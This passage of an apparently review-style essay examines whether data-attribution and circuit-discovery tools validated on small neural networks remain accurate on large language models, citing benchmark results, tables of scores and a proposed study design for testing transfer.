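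An exact derivative still gives only a straight-line prediction, so for the mean it predicts −1.2 instead of −1.5. For the same reason, MAGIC is most accurate when little data is removed. With 1 percent removed, it had an LDS of 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, it scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because the earlier methods predict the average over many training runs and this test used a single fixed run.

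Later tests mostly support these results. The 2026 paper *Bergson*, which describes an open-source library of the same name, retrained GPT-2 400 times and got scores for MAGIC and EK-FAC comparable to the published ones. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) retrained 300 models per setting. For a 92-million-parameter language model, MAGIC scored above 0.99 with either 1 or 5 percent of the data removed. For a ResNet-9, it scored 0.91 with 1 percent removed and 0.78 with 5 percent.

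MAGIC's main drawback is that each test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. It also needs a smooth training procedure, meaning one where small changes in the data weights have predictable effects, and many standard procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand can fix this, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

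Chen and colleagues reduced the computation by measuring combinations of test examples together. Their method SPELL used 50 backward passes for 500 test examples, a tenth as many as MAGIC needs, but scored only 0.34 on the ResNet-9 and 0.39 on the language model with 1 percent removed. They also compared the estimated influences with MAGIC's exact derivatives. With 100 passes on the ResNet-9, the relative error was 0.16 for MAGE, another of their methods, and 0.78 for SPELL. Yet SPELL had the higher LDS, 0.45 against MAGE's 0.34. The relative error depends mostly on test examples with large influences, whereas the LDS weights all test examples equally.

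Gemma-2B is the largest model on which any of these studies checked influence estimates by retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, so their test did not cover its pretraining data. The other language-model tests from 2025 and 2026 also removed only fine-tuning data, but Grosse and colleagues traced the outputs of a model about 26 times as large as Gemma-2B to its pretraining data.

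Retrieval benchmarks avoid retraining. As *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) explains, they test whether a tool ranks known supporting examples first, such as documents that state a given fact. This is practical for larger models, but a document that states a fact can have little effect on the model, for instance if many other documents state it too.

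## Whether accuracy on small models predicts accuracy on large ones

Anyone who trusts a tool on a model too large for an exact check assumes transfer, which can mean three different things.

Suppose that on small networks tool A returns circuits 5 percent larger than the smallest faithful one, and tool B returns circuits 10 percent larger because it never removes pairs of components that cancel out. The strongest claim is that the size of the error carries over to large models, so A's circuits are still about 5 percent too large, or are too large by an amount that a trend predicts. A weaker claim is that the ranking carries over, so A is still more accurate than B. The weakest claim is that only the kinds of failure carry over, so B still keeps cancelling pairs, but nobody knows how many or whether A is still the better tool. Anyone who puts an error bar on a result from a large model relies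 on the strongest claim. The ranking is enough for choosing a tool, and the kinds of failure are enough for deciding what to double-check.

### Reasons to expect transfer

Some errors come from operations that transformers of every size share. A saturated attention weight, one close to 1, has a gradient near zero whether the model has 10 heads or 10,000, so attribution patching will underestimate some effects in both. Testing components one at a time misses backup components in any network that has them. These arguments support only the claim that the same kinds of error can occur in small and large models. They don't show how common the errors are, because a large model could have more or fewer saturated heads than a small one.

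Some circuits also recur across model sizes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used EAP-IG to find circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For indirect object identification, they worked out the algorithm of the 160-million-parameter model by hand. Early heads detect the repeated name, a second group passes this information on, and a last group copies the other name or suppresses the repeated one. They then measured the share of the effect at each step that went through the expected heads. It was generally above 50 percent in all models from 160 million parameters up, and above 70 percent for the last step.

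However, the 160-million-parameter model did not use one type of head that the larger models used. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.9 between the two sizes, depending on the task. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms, and that they studied only one model family.

Their results concern what the models compute, not how accurate the tools are. They also used EAP-IG to find all the circuits, so if it misses the same kind of component at every model size, the circuits would still look consistent.

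### Reasons to doubt it

The instances that a solver can finish are easier than the rest, often in ways that also help the heuristic, so they are not a random sample. For example, He and colleagues could determine the size of the smallest sufficient set of heads in only 6 of 16 combinations of model and task. Suppose researchers try 100 tasks, certify the smallest circuit for 60 of them, and find that a tool matches it on 57. The tool's success rate is 95 percent on the solved tasks but could be anywhere from 57 to 97 percent over all 100.

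Known-mechanism models avoid this problem, but they are unusual in other ways. Gupta and colleagues point out that the one-task models in InterpBench have too few features to show superposition, in which several variables share the same dimensions. Because of superposition, replacing an activation to test one variable in an ordinary language model can disturb others, a difficulty that hardly arises in a one-task model.

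Gupta and colleagues checked how realistic their InterpBench models are. They ran ACDC at a range of thresholds and replaced the components it rejected with averages. For 11 tasks, they compared the resulting accuracy with that of ordinarily trained models. The InterpBench models tracked the ordinary ones more closely than the compiled Tracr models did. The ordinary models were also small and trained on one task, so this comparison doesn't show how close InterpBench models are to a language model.

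The number of valid explanations can grow very quickly with model size, as it did in the XOR networks of Méloux and colleagues. This could make a search easier, since finding any one of them is enough, but it makes overlap with a single reference explanation less meaningful. Errors can also build up with depth. If an estimate loses 5 percent of an effect at each layer, it keeps 81 percent after 4 layers and less than 2 percent after 80. Real errors need not grow this fast, because the estimate is too high at some layers and effects can bypass layers through the residual stream. Zhang and Wang found similar errors for attribution patching in small and large models on the same task, so compounding did not dominate there.

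### Rankings of methods

The best direct evidence on rankings comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran the same circuit discovery methods on four pretrained language models and on an InterpBench-style model that they had trained to identify indirect objects using a known circuit.

For the known circuit, they measured how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above the others (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The pretrained models have no known circuit, so they used the circuit-model distance instead. They built circuits of increasing size from each method's ranking and measured how much of the full model's behaviour each circuit recovered. For example, if the right answer's lead is −2 with every component ablated, 4 in the full model and 2.5 in the circuit, the circuit has recovered 4.5 of 6 points, or 75 percent,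 and falls short by 0.25. The circuit-model distance is the average size of this gap, whether the circuit falls short or overshoots, over circuits containing from 0.1 to 100 percent of the connections, and 0 is best.

These are the results for indirect object identification. "Matched prompts", "averages" and "optimal constants" are the replacement values that EAP used to find its circuits. Mueller and colleagues always used matched prompts for the final scores.

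| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP, optimal constants | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | – |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| EAP, matched prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
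| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Attribution patching of neurons, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Attribution patching of neurons | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Seven methods, not counting the random ranking, have results for every model. The rank correlation between their order on the known circuit and their order on each pretrained model is 0.47 for GPT-2 small, 0.62 for Llama, and 0.67 for Qwen and Gemma. Between any two of the pretrained models, the correlation is at least 0.93, although the largest has nearly 70 times as many parameters as the smallest. This resembles the travelling-salesman results, where changing the type of problem altered the ranking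 much more than changing its size.

One weakness of the comparison is that it covers only seven methods, so a correlation below about 0.79 is compatible with no relationship. Several of the methods are also closely related, and rounding the scores creates ties. The known circuit is scored differently from the pretrained models, which could lower the correlation even if the methods behaved identically on both.

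The agreement among pretrained models is high partly because the comparison includes only methods fast enough to run on all of them. Mueller and colleagues left out any run that would take more than a week, which excluded exact patching of every connection on the two larger models. When all ten methods are included, the correlation between GPT-2 small and Qwen falls from 0.93 to 0.47. Exact patching causes nearly all of this drop, because it is the best method on GPT-2 small and the second worst on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have given it too few examples because it is so slow. They also note that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

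Results from Geng and colleagues avoid the problem of different scores, because they measured agreement with the full model's answers (or valid years, for greater-than) in both groups of models. EAP-IG had the highest average on all ten InterpBench tasks, but on only one of the four pretrained tasks:

| Task in a pretrained model | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing for connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
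| Indirect object | 90.5% | 98.1% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Greater-than | 95.8% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Docstring | 27.9% | 34.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
| Acronym | 84.3% | 83.0% | 85.5% | 33.1% |

Choosing EAP-IG based on InterpBench would still have worked reasonably well, since it was never more than about three points behind the best method. Subnetwork Probing for connections is more worrying. It averaged 98.2 percent on InterpBench and never fell below 93 percent there, but its circuits for completing acronyms agreed with the full model only a third of the time.

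Rankings can also change between pretrained models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition that used the benchmark. One entry, which traces whole paths through the network instead of single connections, tied for the best circuit-model distance on GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but scored 0.57 on Qwen, not far from a random ranking. The winner also depended on which score was used. One team had the strongest results for matching the full model, and another for a score that rewards circuits for favouring the right answer as much as possible. The second team's best method has results only for the two smallest models.

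In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that discards connections whose EAP-IG scores are unstable between random samples of the prompts. On indirect objects, the filter worsened the circuit-model distance from 0.041 to 0.097 for GPT-2 small and from 0.025 to 0.285 for Qwen, but improved it from 0.056 to 0.035 for Gemma, the largest of the three. On multiple-choice questions, it again harmed Qwen and helped Gemma. A researcher who tested the filter only on the smaller models would have rejected it. However, the three models also come from different families, so these results can't show whether size is the reason.

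### Sizes of errors

The evidence that a method's accuracy on small models predicts its accuracy on large ones is poor. On the indirect-object task, the circuit-model distance of EAP-IG hardly changes between GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1 8B, but it varies widely between tasks within one model. On Llama, the activations version scores 0.01 on indirect objects, close to 0 on arithmetic, 0.13 on multiple-choice questions about colours, 0.30 on easy science questions and 0.37 on harder ones. On Gemma-2 2B, the same version scores 0.04 on the easy science questions. The distance on a simple task therefore doesn't predict the distance on a harder one, and small models can do mostly simple tasks.

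A low circuit-model distance is also weak evidence that a method finds good small circuits. The metric weights each range of circuit sizes by the share of connections it spans, so circuits with less than 5 percent of the model's connections get only a twentieth of the weight. The hand-found circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small falls in this range, with about 3 percent of the connections. A method whose circuits recovered none of the model's behavior up to 5 percent of the connections, and all of it from 10 percent on, would score about 0.07.

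Results from known-mechanism models can't be corrected by a constant factor, because the factor changes with the values used to replace activations. In the tests by Geng and colleagues, faithfulness misranked pairs of discovered circuits 2.1 times as often on pretrained models as on InterpBench when the replacement values came from other prompts, 2.3 times as often when they were averages, and 1.4 times as often when they were zeros.

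The size of an approximation's error carries over best from small models to large ones when a single operation causes the error and the task stays the same, as with attribution patching on the indirect-object task. AtP\* remained useful across Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Influence functions are the main counterexample. Their estimates agreed with retraining much less for large image classifiers than for small ones, though noisy reference values caused part of that decline.

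### Kinds of failure

The weakest claim has the best support. In Geng and colleagues' experiment with edited reference circuits, faithfulness misranked some pairs on all fourteen tasks. When replacements came from other prompts, it misranked 4 to 8 percent of pairs on the pretrained tasks and 1 to 16 percent on InterpBench. The failure therefore occurs in both groups, but its frequency on one task does not reliably predict its frequency on another.

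Changing the ablation caused large reversals in both groups. When Geng and colleagues calculated faithfulness by replacing activations with zeros instead of activations from other prompts, the misranking rate rose from 4 to 53 percent on greater-than and from 1 to 70 percent on one InterpBench task. Which ablation does worst also depends on the task. When a reference circuit was compared with an edited one, mean ablation misranked 34 percent of pairs on indirect objects and zero ablation only 4 percent. On greater-than, mean ablation misranked 2 percent and zero ablation 56 percent. Researchers can expect results to depend on the ablation in any model, but they can't infer from a small model which ablation to avoid.

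The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues also shows a similar reversal. On the known circuit, EAP did better with averages (0.78) than with matched prompts (0.73). On the pretrained models, it did better with matched prompts in all eleven combinations of model and task, perhaps partly because the final scores also used matched prompts.

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test. They argue that a tool that can't find the circuit in such simple models won't give faithful results in state-of-the-art ones. This is plausible, but exact patching may be an exception. In the table above, it did worse than chance on the known circuit but best of all on GPT-2 small. The small gradients in InterpBench models may also make plain EAP look worse than it is. Conversely, a tool can do well on a known circuit and badly on larger models. Information flow routes, which picks connections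 by comparing activations and makes no interventions, tied with one version of EAP-IG on the known circuit but did worse than a random ranking on Gemma and Llama.

A failure on a small model is therefore most informative when researchers know its cause and can check whether the cause is also present in the large model. If the cause is saturation, they can record the large model's attention weights and count how many are close to 0 or 1.

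### Models with tens of billions of parameters

In an early large-scale test in 2023, Tom Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. Activation patching and other standard techniques identified a small set of important heads and MLP blocks. Explaining what the heads do was harder. Some of the heads that select the correct letter seemed to track an answer's position in the list, such as "the third item". This explanation worked for the usual labels but only partly when the labels were random letters. The study showed that the tools can run on a large model, but it had no exact answer to compare the resulting circuit with.

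Later tests on smaller models found more support for a position variable. Mueller and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find directions that carry the correct answer's position, then copied the activations along those directions from one question to another, including questions with random letters. Arad and colleagues report that when activations were copied at the best layer, Qwen-2.5 0.5B gave the expected answer 100 percent of the time, Gemma-2 2B 93 percent and Llama-3.1 8B 91 percent. A similar variable may therefore exist in models of very different sizes, although a search that optimizes for an effect can find directions that the model doesn't normally use.

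Tools for models with billions of parameters have become easier to use, but they have been tested unevenly. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a software library with 13 circuit discovery algorithms. They tested six on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and the other seven only on indirect object identification in GPT-2. They also warn that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, so their library reports several checks instead of a single faithfulness score.

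Patching also requires access to activations, which companies generally don't offer for their most capable models, so outside researchers have to rely on open models. The largest model in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark has 8 billion parameters.

### Partial checks for models too large to solve

Researchers can solve parts of the problem exactly even when they can't solve all of it. They can patch the components that a tool ranks highest and run the random-subset test of Kramár and colleagues on the rest. Neither check shows whether the components together form a good circuit.

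Lower bounds on the size of the smallest circuit limit the optimality gap, but they become less useful when circuits are large. Suppose a tool returns a circuit of 60 heads, and researchers have ruled out every circuit of one or two heads. The smallest circuit then has at least three heads, so the tool's circuit could be optimal or have as many as 57 heads too many. Bounds from blocking sets can be tighter, but they require monotonicity and get weaker when the model has many backups.

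Researchers can also solve a sub-network exactly and leave the rest of the model unchanged. With 16 heads from a large model, they can test all 65,536 subsets, find the smallest one that works, and run the fast tool on the same 16 heads. Comparing the two results measures an optimality gap inside the large model. The result applies only to the chosen group, which researchers usually select with a heuristic. Adding some randomly drawn groups would show how much that choice matters.

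Nikankin and colleagues solved one stage of circuit discovery exactly in models of up to 2 billion parameters. The usual greedy method builds a circuit backwards from the output by adding connections with high EAP-IG scores. The researchers instead used integer programming to find the connected circuit with the highest total score for a given number of connections. These circuits had significantly higher total scores than the greedy ones but were hardly more faithful. On validation prompts, the exact method lowered the distance between circuit and model in all three tests on GPT-2 small and Qwen, but raised it in all three on Gemma.

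This is an objective mismatch, because the sum of the connections' scores isn't their joint effect. A small optimality gap on this objective would therefore be a poor reason to trust a tool on a large model. The solver also scaled poorly, which kept Nikankin and colleagues from using the larger models.

### Compact proofs of model performance

An explanation can also be useful because it shortens a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs gives its exact accuracy. They then found that the single attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output.

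This explanation allowed shorter proofs that a model's accuracy is at least some figure. One proof checks only simple inputs with at most three different numbers. For this type of model, if the answer is right on all the simple inputs related to a given input, it is also right on that input. Even shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They put separate limits on different parts of the calculation and assume that the parts combine in the worst possible way. The table gives averages over the 151 models:

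| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check simple inputs | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Limit the parts separately | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating averages from variations | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The proofs in the last two rows differ in one step. Some quantities depend strongly on one number and only slightly on another. The better proof uses the exact average over the second number and assumes the worst case only for the small variation around that average. This doubles the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

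The guarantees loosen as models grow, for two reasons. The first is that researchers have to use shorter proofs, which give weaker guarantees, because longer ones take too much computation. If the range of numbers becomes ten times as large, checking every input takes 100,000 times as many operations, checking simple inputs takes 1,000 times as many, and the shortest proofs take about 100 times as many.

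The second reason is that worst-case errors compound. Suppose 10,000 unexplained terms are each off by 0.001 in an unknown direction. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel and add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 10. Adding a layer can widen this gap. Even with one layer, when Gross and colleagues replaced each matrix in the attention calculation with a simple approximation, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suggest that estimates for typical cases may have to replace worst-case guarantees.

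The proofs can still help grade explanations. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was usually tighter for models whose attention scores matched the simple explanation more closely. This comparison does not require an exact answer for the best explanation. However, the proofs do not show that an explanation is the smallest or the only one, and Gross and colleagues left models with MLP blocks or normalization layers to future work.

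### A study that would test transfer

Researchers could test transfer directly by solving a series of sizes exactly and predicting each new result before they measure it:

1. Fix the task, the objective, the ablation and the score.
2. Train many networks at each of several sizes, and find the smallest faithful circuit in each.
3. Run the heuristic on the same networks and fit its optimality gap against size.
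4. Publish a prediction for the next size, with a margin of error.
5. Solve the next size and compare.

Suppose the average gap is 4 percent with 8 components, 6 percent with 12 and 9 percent with 16. A straight line fitted to these figures predicts 11.3 percent with 20 components, while a curve that multiplies the gap by 1.5 at each step predicts 13.5 percent. Testing all 1,048,576 subsets of 20 components is feasible, so these predictions can be checked. If the gap varies between networks with a standard deviation of 5 points, testing 100 networks gives a standard error of 0.5 points for the average gap, which is small enough to tell the two predictions apart.

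A correct prediction at 20 components would justify only a modest extrapolation. At 144 components, the number of heads in GPT-2 small, the straight line predicts a gap of 89 percent and the curve predicts almost 4 million percent. The second figure is impossible, because a circuit of all 144 heads is only 14,300 percent larger than a circuit of one. The curve would have to flatten at some point, but results from the small networks can't show where.

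The same data would test the two weaker claims. If one tool starts with a smaller gap than another but gets worse faster, their ranking should reverse at the size where the fitted lines cross. The range of sizes has to be wide, because Clarke-Wright's lead over Christofides at 100 cities was gone by 1,000. To test the claim about kinds of failure, researchers could predict what share of the excess components will be cancelling pairs.

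Researchers should vary depth, width and the number of tasks separately, as Hooker recommended for experiments on heuristics. At each size, they could also train some networks normally and others to follow a built-in mechanism. That would separate the effect of size from the effect of model type, which existing benchmarks mix together. Beyond about 30 components, they would have to replace enumeration with branch and bound, statistical certificates or exact solutions of sub-networks. The Pythia models would suit this stage because they share their training data and much of their design.

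The solver will probably fail on some networks. For those, researchers can report the range of gaps between the best lower bound and the heuristic's result. Dropping these networks would remove the hardest cases from the larger sizes first, and the tool could seem to improve with size when it was getting worse.
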